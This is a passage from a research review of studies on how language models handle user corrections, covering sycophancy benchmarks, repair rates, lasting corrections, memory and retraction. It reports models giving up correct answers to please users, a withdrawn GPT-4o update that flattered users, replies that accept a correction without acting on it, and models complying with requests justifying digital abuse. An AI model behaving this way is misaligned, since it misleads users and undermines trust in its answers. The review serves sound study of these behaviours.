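Users can help a model improve its answer without supplying the whole answer themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions that models made with and without feedback. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert a mistake into each. In one example, removing the last few words of a command to delete inactive accounts made it delete every account. Gemini also wrote three comments on each mistake, as a user might. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the flawed answers.

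| Feedback | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the paper's text gives the small model 42.7% and 77.9% for the first and last rows.)

The small model gained about 32 points from full feedback, and almost half of that gain came when the feedback went from naming the problem to explaining how to fix it. The large model found most of the mistakes unaided. Both models improved somewhat when told only that a problem existed, whereas on trivia the same information mainly damaged Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The answers in this experiment were long and their mistakes were visible, so a model that knew there was a mistake could look for it. However, every answer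 had a mistake, so there were no correct answers to damage.

As with Tsui's inserted errors, the rates are probably higher than they would be for a model's own mistakes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model resolved 70% of the complaints without seeing them and 89% after seeing them, while the small model resolved 26% and 53%. This comparison is biased in favour of feedback, because the judge scored whether the revision dealt with the user's complaint, and a reviser that had not seen the complaint had to guess what it was. The judge, another language model, also agreed poorly with a human check on these conversations. Its kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted mistakes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

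The researchers also tested whether a model comparing two revisions would prefer the corrected one. They selected cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed an inserted mistake and the revision without feedback had not, then asked a stronger Gemini model to judge which was better. The judge chose the corrected revision only 55% of the time for the large reviser. It chose the corrected revision 81% of the time for the small reviser, Qwen, probably because the mistakes Qwen missed were easier for the judge to see. An evaluation that relies on a model's general preference can therefore miss real corrections, especially when the errors are ones a model most needs outside help to fix.

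### Repair in conversation

In linguistics, *repair* means dealing with trouble in a conversation, such as a mishearing or a mistake. Often the listener only signals the trouble ("Are you sure?") and the speaker corrects it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* tested whether this works with five models on about 5,100 school mathematics problems, roughly half of which had no answer because, for example, they left out a necessary number.

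The models usually answered the solvable problems correctly, but gave a number for more than half of the impossible ones. The user then asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its particular answer, or suggested 36, which was never correct. When the first answer was wrong, either question was a fair prompt to reconsider, though the user hadn't said there was an error.

GPT-4o kept most of its wrong answers. The Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but kept only 57% to 69% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers to solvable problems and corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong ones, although it had only about fifty wrong ones. On impossible problems, it corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers after the neutral questions and 13% after the suggestion of 36.

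The text of each impossible problem contains everything a model needs to see that the problem has no answer. In the study, an estimated 70% of Claude's wrong answers to these problems and 60% of GPT-4o's mentioned the difficulty but gave a number anyway, according to a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time. A missing fact cannot explain why a model keeps such an answer. But "Are you sure?" does not identify what is wrong, and a model that has already noted the difficulty and made a reasonable assumption may have no cause to change its reply.

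### Three explanations and how to separate them

One could conclude from these experiments that models resist correction, that the feedback lacked something the models needed, or that models accept answers without accepting, or even considering, the reasons for them.

Missing information best explains most of the trivia results, and it fits Qwen3-8B's steady gains as the feedback became more specific. It does not explain why a solver would choose option B again after nine rounds of being told that B was wrong, so there is some real resistance, at least in the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. The third explanation fits the finding that small models readily adopted both right and wrong answers. It is compatible with the first, because a model could ignore an explanation of its error and still copy an answer.

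The disease problem from the start of this report shows how to test them against one another. The model has answered 90%, and does so again when the user asks it to reconsider. In separate copies of the conversation, the user then sends one of four messages:

1. The model has ignored how rare the disease is.
2. The answer is 9.2%.
3. The model has ignored how rare the disease is, and the answer is 9.2%.
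4. The model has ignored how rare the disease is, and the answer is 20%.

Each conversation continues with the second disease, for which the right answer is about 14%. A model that answers 9.2% after the second message and then 80% for the second disease has accepted the user's answer without correcting its inference. A model that gets both problems right after the first message has used the reason, since that message gave no answer to copy. In the fourth message, the reason conflicts with the user's answer of 20%, so a model that follows the reason should reject that number, while one that follows the user's answer will repeat it.

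To distinguish resistance from missing information, the researchers would also give the sentence about rarity as a hint in a fresh conversation, before the model's first attempt. If the model then solves the problem, the sentence contains enough information. If the same sentence fails as an objection to an earlier answer of 90%, the earlier answer or the form of the objection must be preventing the correction. If the sentence fails in both cases, the model needed more information, and it would be a mistake to call it resistant.

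The researchers would need many problems that the model reliably gets wrong without help, because a single problem would prove little. The problems should also require an inference. For a trivia question, there is often no reason to give besides the answer itself, so the first two messages would be hard to tell apart.

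## Experiments in which a model is wrongly contradicted

Researchers also have to object to right answers, because a model that agrees with a true objection might have agreed with a false one too. Suppose a model gives up 60% of its wrong answers when a user objects to them. If it also gives up 60% of its right answers, its change of mind is no evidence that the first answer was wrong. If it gives up only 5% of its right answers, a change of mind is good evidence of a mistake.

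Whether a change of answer is sycophantic depends on how much change the evidence warrants. In most experiments, the user asserts something false and gives no reason for it, so researchers don't have to judge how much change is warranted.

### Changes toward the truth and away from it

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that the major chat assistants abandoned their answers when challenged and repeated users' errors. They traced part of this to the ratings that developers use in post-training. *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between replies and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being preferred by about 6%. That advantage is small in one comparison, but post-training can amplify it. Also in 2023, Laban and colleagues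 challenged models' answers in the FlipFlop experiment and found that the models' accuracy fell.

A fall in accuracy combines two kinds of change. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, separates *progressive* changes, from wrong to right, and *regressive* ones, from right to wrong. On mathematics and medical questions, the overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, mostly from progressive changes. It is odd to count progressive changes as sycophancy, because a model that accepted every true objection and rejected every false one would still have a high rate if many of its first answers were wrong. The repair and damage rates avoid this problem because each has its own denominator.

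Çelebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a confident false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. They sorted the pairs of answers into eight categories by whether the first answer was right, whether the model changed it, and whether the second answer matched the expert's claim. For example, "sycophantic compliance" means dropping a right answer for the expert's wrong one, and "reinforced error" means giving the expert's wrong answer both times.

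Their main measure is the *follow rate*, the share of all second answers that match the false claim. It includes reinforced errors, although the expert did not change those answers. The counts in each category allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Right without the claim | Right answers lost | Follow rate | Share of follows that were already the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 93% | 94% | 19% |
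| GPT-4 | 72% | 75% | 80% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 39% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 7% | 11% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 4% | 10% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-5 changed 10 of its 1,201 right answers to wrong ones, so even its low follow rate overstates how easily the expert changed its answers. It did worse on 100 harder questions without answer options, adopting the false claim 14% of the time.

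The expert was always wrong, so a model that ignored everything users said would get a perfect score. The results show that GPT-5 resists false claims much better than GPT-4, but they don't show whether it is better at telling false claims from true ones.

### Who objects, and in what words

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's claimed expertise affects how often seven fairly small models agree with a wrong answer. When the user said "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed agreement by at most 4.4 points for any model, although an expert's claim should carry more weight. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, raising agreement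 by an average of 13.6 points.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested each of five newer models on image questions it had already answered correctly. When the false claim came with the question, a bare statement of the wrong answer overturned the most right answers, 58% on average. Claims backed by authority overturned 45%, and expressions of strong conviction about 24%.

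Grok-4.2-Reasoning gave up 37% of its right answers when the claim came before it had answered, but only 11% when the claim came afterward. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 40% to 51%. So answering first makes some models less likely to give up a right answer and others more likely.

The finding about conviction conflicts with Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. They asked six models contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and told them either that the answer was probably yes or that it was probably no. Their score is

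S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when nudged toward yes) / P(yes, when nudged toward no)]

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. If a model says yes 60% of the time after one nudge and 30% after the other, S is about 0.3. Scores generally rose as the user expressed more certainty, and were highest when the user phrased the nudge as a command. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite experiments by Dubois and colleagues (2026), who found much less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they made statements.

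The two studies differ in their questions as well as their wording, and a user's confidence may influence a model more on a matter of opinion than on a question it can check by looking at a picture. Very high values of S also need careful interpretation, because they can depend heavily on the choice of constant. Mistral Large 3, for example, scored 5.97 under one kind of nudge when choosing between two written answers. With a constant of one in a million, a model would get that score if it picked the first answer 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other.

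### Contradicting every answer

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied the repeated feedback received by *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was genuine. Their initial accuracy was only 52% to 74%. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 16% to 34% when the user said "I think you're wrong" and asserted the opposite.

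Jittham calls the second message "false pressure", but when the model had been wrong, the user was correcting it. The experiment therefore includes both justified and unjustified objections in the same words, which makes it more useful than its description suggests.

The published figures are inconsistent. The models abandoned right answers in 19.4% of trials and corrected wrong ones in about 6%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points.

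If the first set of figures is correct, the models gave up about 32% of their right answers and 15% of their wrong ones. If the accuracy figures and the total number of changes are correct, the shares are about 26% and 24%. Either way, the models were no more likely to yield when the user was right than when the user was wrong.

Other claims in the paper have less support. The models used no tools and did no planning, so the experiment tests how models respond to follow-up messages more than how agents behave. Jittham also writes that more capable models drifted further toward agreement, but reasoning models and ordinary ones shifted by almost the same amount (11.3 and 11.0 points).

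### How far an answer should move

Giving up a right answer is sometimes reasonable. A doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis should become less sure when a good colleague disagrees, even if the colleague turns out to be wrong. Bayes' rule, which gave the answer to the disease problem, also determines how much less sure the doctor should be.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and there is a probability p that it is right. Let f be the chance that the user objects to a right answer, and t the chance that the user objects to a wrong one. After an objection,

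P(right) = pf / [pf + (1 − p)t]

Take p = 0.80 and a user who judges such answers correctly 70% of the time. This user objects to 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should keep its answer and say that it is less sure. If the user judged correctly 90% of the time, the probability that the model's answer is right would be about 0.31, and the model should switch. On a yes-or-no question, the model should switch when the user is more reliable than it is, provided the user is equally good at judging right and wrong answers.

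If a user repeats an objection without giving a new reason, the model's confidence in its answer should change little, because the second message is not independent of the first. A model that treated the two as independent would lower its confidence from 63% to 42% and change its answer just because the user insisted.

A user who objects to every answer, as in Jittham's experiment, provides no information about which answers are right, because f and t are equal. But a model that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect this. It has to judge the objection by how reliable users generally are, so giving up some of the right answers may have been reasonable.

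Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to measure sycophancy against a Bayesian standard, without an answer key. They asked models how likely an outcome X was, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. From these answers they calculated how likely each model *should* think X is, given E. They then asked the model directly how likely X was, given E, in three versions: with no opinion stated, with a named third party who believed X, and with a user who believed X.

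Their *descriptive* measure is the change in log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], between two of these versions. The change from the third-party version to the user version measures the effect of the belief being the user's own. It was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the logarithms are natural, these shifts would raise a probability of 50% to about 76% and 52%. For GPT-4o-mini, the third party's opinion had a larger effect (0.32) than the additional effect of attributing it to the user (0.08), so most of what would count as sycophancy in a simple before-and-after test was a response to an opinion regardless of who held it.

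Responding more strongly to the user than to the third party may be rational. The third party was identified only by a first name, and a model might reasonably suppose that the user knows more about the situation.

The *normative* measure is whether the user's opinion moves the model further from its own Bayesian answer. The models were far from consistent even with no opinion in the prompt, with a typical error between 20 and 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion increased the error where a model had already put X too high, and usually reduced it where the model had put X too low. Atwell and colleagues describe the reduction as being right for the wrong reason. However, both results are largely arithmetic, because the opinion pushes the estimate up, which must increase the error if the estimate is already too high.

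Using this measure to judge how models handle disagreement has a more serious problem. The Bayesian answer accounts for the evidence E but gives the user's opinion no weight, so the measure would count the reasonable move from 80% to 63% as an error. A complete standard would need an estimate of the user's reliability, which is usually unknown.

Kumaran and colleagues (2025) describe two departures from the Bayesian ideal. Models are overconfident in their initial choices and underconfident once someone criticises them. These errors can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time but reasons as if it were 95% sure, and treats a user who is 70% reliable as if he were 92% reliable. After the user objects, the model's confidence falls to about 62%, almost exactly what a correct calculation gives. An experiment that measured only confidence after an objection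 would miss both errors, though the model would be much too confident whenever nobody objected.

### Sycophancy as a form of updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the usual explanation of sycophancy, that post-training rewards models for winning users' approval, gives the user too large a role. They call it *in-context updating* when a model revises an answer because of new information in its context. This is usually desirable, but they think sycophancy about facts occurs when the model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight.

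One study took questions that four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user, and more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 90%. The user had more influence than an unnamed acquaintance. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user. So these models weigh credentials, at least those of third parties, unlike the smaller models that ignored users' claims about themselves.

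Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer, or that only a private grader would. If the models were trying to please the user, they should have been less sycophantic in private. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

This is good evidence that the models were not calculating how to please a particular reader. It is weaker evidence against the usual explanation of where the behaviour came from, because post-training could produce a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on who is reading.

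If sycophancy and useful updating are one process, reducing one should reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a set of questions, half of which the model had first answered wrongly. For that half, the suggestion it then received was true. Claude Opus 5 was much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time against Sonnet's 78%. But it was also less responsive to a trustworthy source, adopting its suggestion only 27% of the time against Sonnet's 98%. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model, making it less responsive to good sources as well as to users.

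To look for a common cause inside the model, they turned to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public. They estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would discourage sycophantic replies, using

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is a number that rises as a reply becomes less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in ten million.

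After the intervention, the share of answers that Llama changed under user pressure fell from 57% to 38%, while removing random weights of similar size made no difference. General abilities stayed about the same, but both models also responded less to reliable sources. In Llama, the influence of a user's wrong assertion, measured in log-odds, fell by 35%, and that of a reliable source's right assertion fell by 53%. The intervention therefore reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the corresponding falls were 42% and 25%, so it reduced sycophancy more than useful updating.

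The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so a third suggests that the two behaviours share part of their machinery but not all of it. (Other work on circuits linked to sycophancy belongs with the measurements inside models.)

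Because the overlap is only partial, training could reduce one behaviour without reducing the other. Training on false objections alone would not ensure this, because a model could succeed by never changing its answer. The training examples would also need true objections, preferably worded the same way as the false ones, so that the model has to consider the question to determine when to yield.

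Bhalla and Gligorić tested two remedies for sycophancy. They found that instructing models not to be sycophantic made some of them more so. Having models consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite worked better, and they report that models still responded to real evidence. But this method made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against the user, lean further that way.

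Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probability estimates. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, which alone would suggest that the problem was almost solved, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used, after widespread complaints that the updated model agreed with people too readily. Jittham recounts that users reported it endorsing obviously false claims and reinforcing worrying beliefs, and that OpenAI acknowledged the problem.

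The episode shows that a company can release a sycophantic model to the public, and that versions of the same model can differ enough in sycophancy for ordinary users to notice. This supports the view that sycophancy depends on training choices. It cannot show which choice was responsible, because withdrawing an update reverses all its changes at once.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update also cannot show how often the model gave way. Complaints come from people who noticed that the model was flattering them, and someone who happily accepted a false confirmation had no reason to complain. No one tested the two versions on matched true and false objections as part of the withdrawal, so it does not show that the replacement was better at telling them apart.

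Much of the criticism was also about the model validating people's feelings and beliefs, which is different from abandoning a correct answer to a factual question. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that excessive praise and validation share a mechanism with deference about facts, so a method that reduces one may do little to reduce the other.

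## Tests of whether a correction lasts

Most of the experiments so far scored the answer a model gave right after an objection. A correction can also fail later. The model may accept it in the first line of a reply and ignore it further down, go back to the old answer later in the conversation, or make the same mistake in a new conversation.

### The rest of the answer

Suppose a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a software release failed. The model acknowledges this and adds the technical causes, but still plays down the failure, as it might for a board.

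Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, use this example to introduce *old-hypothesis contamination*, which occurs when the final answer retains traces, in its wording, ideas or structure, of an interpretation that the user has ruled out. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, with 290 tasks in the main set. Each task began with an ambiguous request, which a later message clarified. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers.

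| Task | Successful | Average contamination | Acknowledged the clarification | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

(The first two columns of figures come from one experiment and the last two from another.)

Lin and colleagues think coding did worst because early assumptions become part of a program's structure. A writer can fix the tone of a memo sentence by sentence, but a wrong assumption about what data a function receives affects all the code that depends on it. This is plausible, though the coding tasks may also have been harder to begin with.

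Contamination cannot explain most of the coding failures. It is scored from 0 up to at least 2. If the scores are whole numbers, an average of 0.256 means that at most about a quarter of the coding answers contained any trace of the old interpretation. Three-quarters of the answers failed, so at least about half of all the answers failed without any trace that the judge could find.

The last two columns show how far acknowledging a correction differs from acting on it. In coding, acknowledgement was 7.1 points more common than revision, so at least 7% of replies accepted the clarification without acting on it. In writing, revision was 10.3 points more common, so at least 10% of replies made the change without mentioning it. Whether a reply acknowledges a correction is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it makes the change. Even in coding, only a minority of replies accepted a correction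 and then ignored it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own answers as well as Flash's, so it may have misread a request the same way when answering and when judging. A judge can also detect only that an answer resembles the old interpretation, not whether that interpretation caused the resemblance. If a function keeps its original name, the name may be left over from the old interpretation, or it may still be right. One check is to count the "traces" the judge finds when the request was clear from the start. Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison and report that contamination did not follow the expected order for every model. Some of what the judge counted may therefore be ordinary overlap.

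In a small further test, the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. This *explicit rollback* reduced average contamination from 0.100 to zero and raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. Those rates would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the answers still failed, and Lin and colleagues present the result as a check on their explanation, not as a remedy.

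If a trace does come from the old interpretation, it is close to a suppressed error, because the model's work still depends on an assumption it no longer states.

### The rest of the conversation

Lin and colleagues also varied the order in which the models received the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 54.2% of cases when it got a full request, 50.0% when the clarification came before the ambiguous request, and 42.8% when it came after. For Flash, the figures were 62.3%, 55.4% and 45.7%. The models did worst when the clarification came last, although a simple bias toward recent text should have helped them there. The researchers do not rule out other effects of position.

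An earlier and much larger experiment found a similar problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and said only later that Jay needed 60 snowballs and that two melted every 15 minutes. A model that answered early had to guess these details, then drop its guesses as the user supplied the facts.

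Across 15 models, scores were an average of 39% lower when models received an instruction one piece at a time instead of all at once. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single list, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled, which means they could often still do the task, but much less reliably. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

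In one variation, the user revealed everything piece by piece, then restated all of it in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% without the restatement and 76.6% with it. When it received the same information as a list at the start of a conversation, it scored 90.9%. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something in the earlier conversation must account for the remaining 14-point gap. Laban and colleagues put much of the blame on models relying too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

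However, these users never said that an answer was wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the failures come from a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. A user who adds a detail without objecting to a draft may seem to have accepted the rest of it. This could explain why a model keeps its early guesses, but it explains less well why failures remain after the user has restated the whole request.

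Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies make its last answer worse. They replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes, so removing all of them probably helped in some conversations and hurt in others.

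The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, but at most positions replacing the reply made no difference. The 63.7% figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because each conversation was replayed about six times and some would have gone better on another try by luck.

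*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models using software tools tend to repeat a command that has just failed. This happened with several kinds of error message, so the wording of one message was not the cause. It may be because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, which now includes the failed command. The models tested had fewer than two billion weights, so the result may not apply to large ones.

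### New conversations

An old error is likely to return in a new conversation because the weights have not changed and the correction is no longer in the context. This is why starting a new conversation did not help with the persistent trivia errors described earlier.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* gives figures for the recurrence of harmful writing, not of reasoning errors. The researchers sent each of six models 1,600 requests for text justifying digital abuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 and ChatGPT 5.2 with 142. The researchers then criticised each reply and sent the same requests in new sessions.

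| Model | Complied at first | Complied again the same day | Complied again after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |

The researchers measured these figures, but they inferred the overall rates they give for the later sessions, such as 3.25% for Claude on the same day. They assumed that the model would again refuse every request it had refused the first time, and did not send those requests again. A model's replies vary, so it might have complied with a few of them, and the true overall rates could be higher.

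In the study's figure of "100% within-session repair", a model counted as repaired if it acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism. The study does not describe sending the request again later in the same session, so the result shows that the models accepted the criticism but doesn't show whether they would have refused the next time.

The study also does not describe a comparison group of requests that nobody criticised. Because the sessions were independent, the 96% to 100% mostly measures how consistently a model responds to the same request. It still shows that these replies were not rare accidents.

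### What stored memory can change

Memory features, which insert saved notes into new conversations, can make a correction last. This works only if the software saves the correction and retrieves it in the right conversation, and the model then applies it.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives an invented example of a correction that does not last. A user has favism, an inherited condition that makes certain drugs dangerous, and the software has saved this fact. The user reports symptoms of a bladder infection, and the model suggests aspirin. When the user objects, the model drops aspirin but does not apply the reason for dropping it to its next suggestion, an antibiotic that carries the same kind of risk.

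The note's content also matters. For the disease problem at the start of this report, the note "the answer is 9.2%" would be useless for a disease with a different base rate, while "take account of how rare the disease is" could help with both diseases.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of model-written summaries presented an unresolved ambiguity as settled. Using summaries instead of the full conversation raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also raised average contamination from 0.177 to 0.228.

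Text placed in the context beforehand can still be very effective. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, some requests began with a short preamble saying that supporting digital abuse was harmful and citing a European directive. The six models refused 1,918 of these 1,920 requests, although four of them had refused almost none without the preamble. A memory feature could insert such a preamble automatically. But the researchers wrote it for exactly these requests and tried it only on harmful ones, so the result does not show whether it would also make the models refuse harmless requests.

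### New problems

Few studies give a corrected model a transfer test, which is a new problem that invites the same wrong inference. The closest work is about agents that keep records of past tasks.

In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) let an agent fail a task, then gave it feedback until its work was accepted, saving the record at both points. Separate copies of the agent then attempted a related task with the record of the failure, the longer record that included the correction, or no record. The researchers used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, which covers insurance and consulting, and 100 pairs from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. They ran the APEX pairs both with and without the files from the first task.

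| Tasks | No record | Record of the failure | Record including the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| APEX, with files | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| APEX, without files | 47% | 45% | 45% |

In ThinkingBox, the record of the failure did considerable harm, and the repair more than reversed it. The agent completed 46 tasks with the repaired record but not with the record of the failure. It had completed 22 of these with no record, so almost half of the apparent benefit came from undoing that harm. The evidence is also weaker than 100 pairs suggests, because the pairs came from only 15 groups of similar tasks. In APEX, the repair made no clear difference.

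Much of the benefit in ThinkingBox came from a rule that applied to many tasks, which was to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards. Violations fell from 55 to 2. In APEX, a correction sometimes carried over to tasks where it did not apply. In one new task, the agent had to discount future payments from the middle of each year, but its notes recorded that the user had approved discounting from the end of the year. The agent calculated both versions and chose the wrong one. It had passed the same task without the notes.

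This tests transfer, but a study of suppressed errors needs a slightly different test. Zhang and Lin paired related tasks but did not choose them to produce the same mistake. The repaired record also included a complete successful attempt, so the agent may have copied a working method without correcting the inference that led to the failure.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports clearer transfer in a narrow task. The researchers collected corrections from 10-by-10 mazes and gave them to a model solving 15-by-15 mazes. A typical correction listed the moves available from one square. Success rose from 9% to 49%, compared with 57% on mazes of the original size. The larger mazes contained positions and walls that the smaller ones did not, so the model could not simply have copied the moves. It may have learned the rule that walls block movement, although many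 worked examples can improve a model's performance whether or not they correct its mistakes.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) is closer to a full transfer test. It includes 60 pairs of tasks in which the same kind of error can occur in a different form, and 60 pairs in which the second task looks similar but the correction no longer applies. The second set matters because a model could pass the first by applying the correction everywhere.

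Another approach is to ask a model for its rule as well as its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a study by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which found that reasoning models could do well on visual puzzles using surface-level shortcuts. Researchers told the magazine that negative findings may not always hold for the newest models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models solved such puzzles and stated the rules they had used, and people judged whether those rules were correct. The stated rules nearly always matched the models' answers. But a rule can match an answer without having produced it, so a transfer test is still necessary.

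The missing experiment would combine these ideas. A user would correct the model's answer of 90% to the original disease problem by explaining the base rate, then pose one of two new problems. The first is the second disease, for which the old inference gives 80% and the right answer is about 14%. The second is a look-alike in which half the people tested have the disease, and the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people:

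(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

The tempting answer is correct for this disease. A model that had only learned to give a low number would be roughly right about the second disease but far off here.

The researchers would pose the new problems immediately after the correction, after twenty unrelated messages, and in new conversations with and without a stored note. They would also need conversations with no correction, to see how often the model makes the mistake anyway. To test current models, they would first have to replace the disease problem with inferences that these models reliably get wrong and that lead to answers as easy to recognise as 80%.

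## Measurements inside the model: does it register the error?

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may not have registered the error, or it may have registered it without mentioning it. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined models' activations to tell them apart. Two of these studies seem to disagree. One concludes that models fail to retract wrong answers because they represent those answers as correct when giving them. The other concludes that models register that a user's claim is false and then go along with it.

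### Wrong answers that a model could have taken back

Suppose a user asks for a politician who was born in New York City, and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, the same model gives Clinton's birthplace as Chicago, so it has the information to reject its first answer.

Yang and Jia (2025) collected cases like this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* to study *retraction*, in which a model immediately acknowledges, without prompting, that the answer it has just given is wrong. Some of their questions asked for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, and others for the child of a named parent. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions contradicted it. Then they put the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

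The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On the questions about parents, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively.

Llama ended its reply right after the answer in 74% of the birthplace cases, so it often had no chance to retract. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers. This resembles the effect of adding "Wait" in Tsui's experiments. But adding "is" made almost no difference on the questions about parents. Qwen and Olmo also seldom stopped early on the birthplace questions, yet they retracted even less than Llama.

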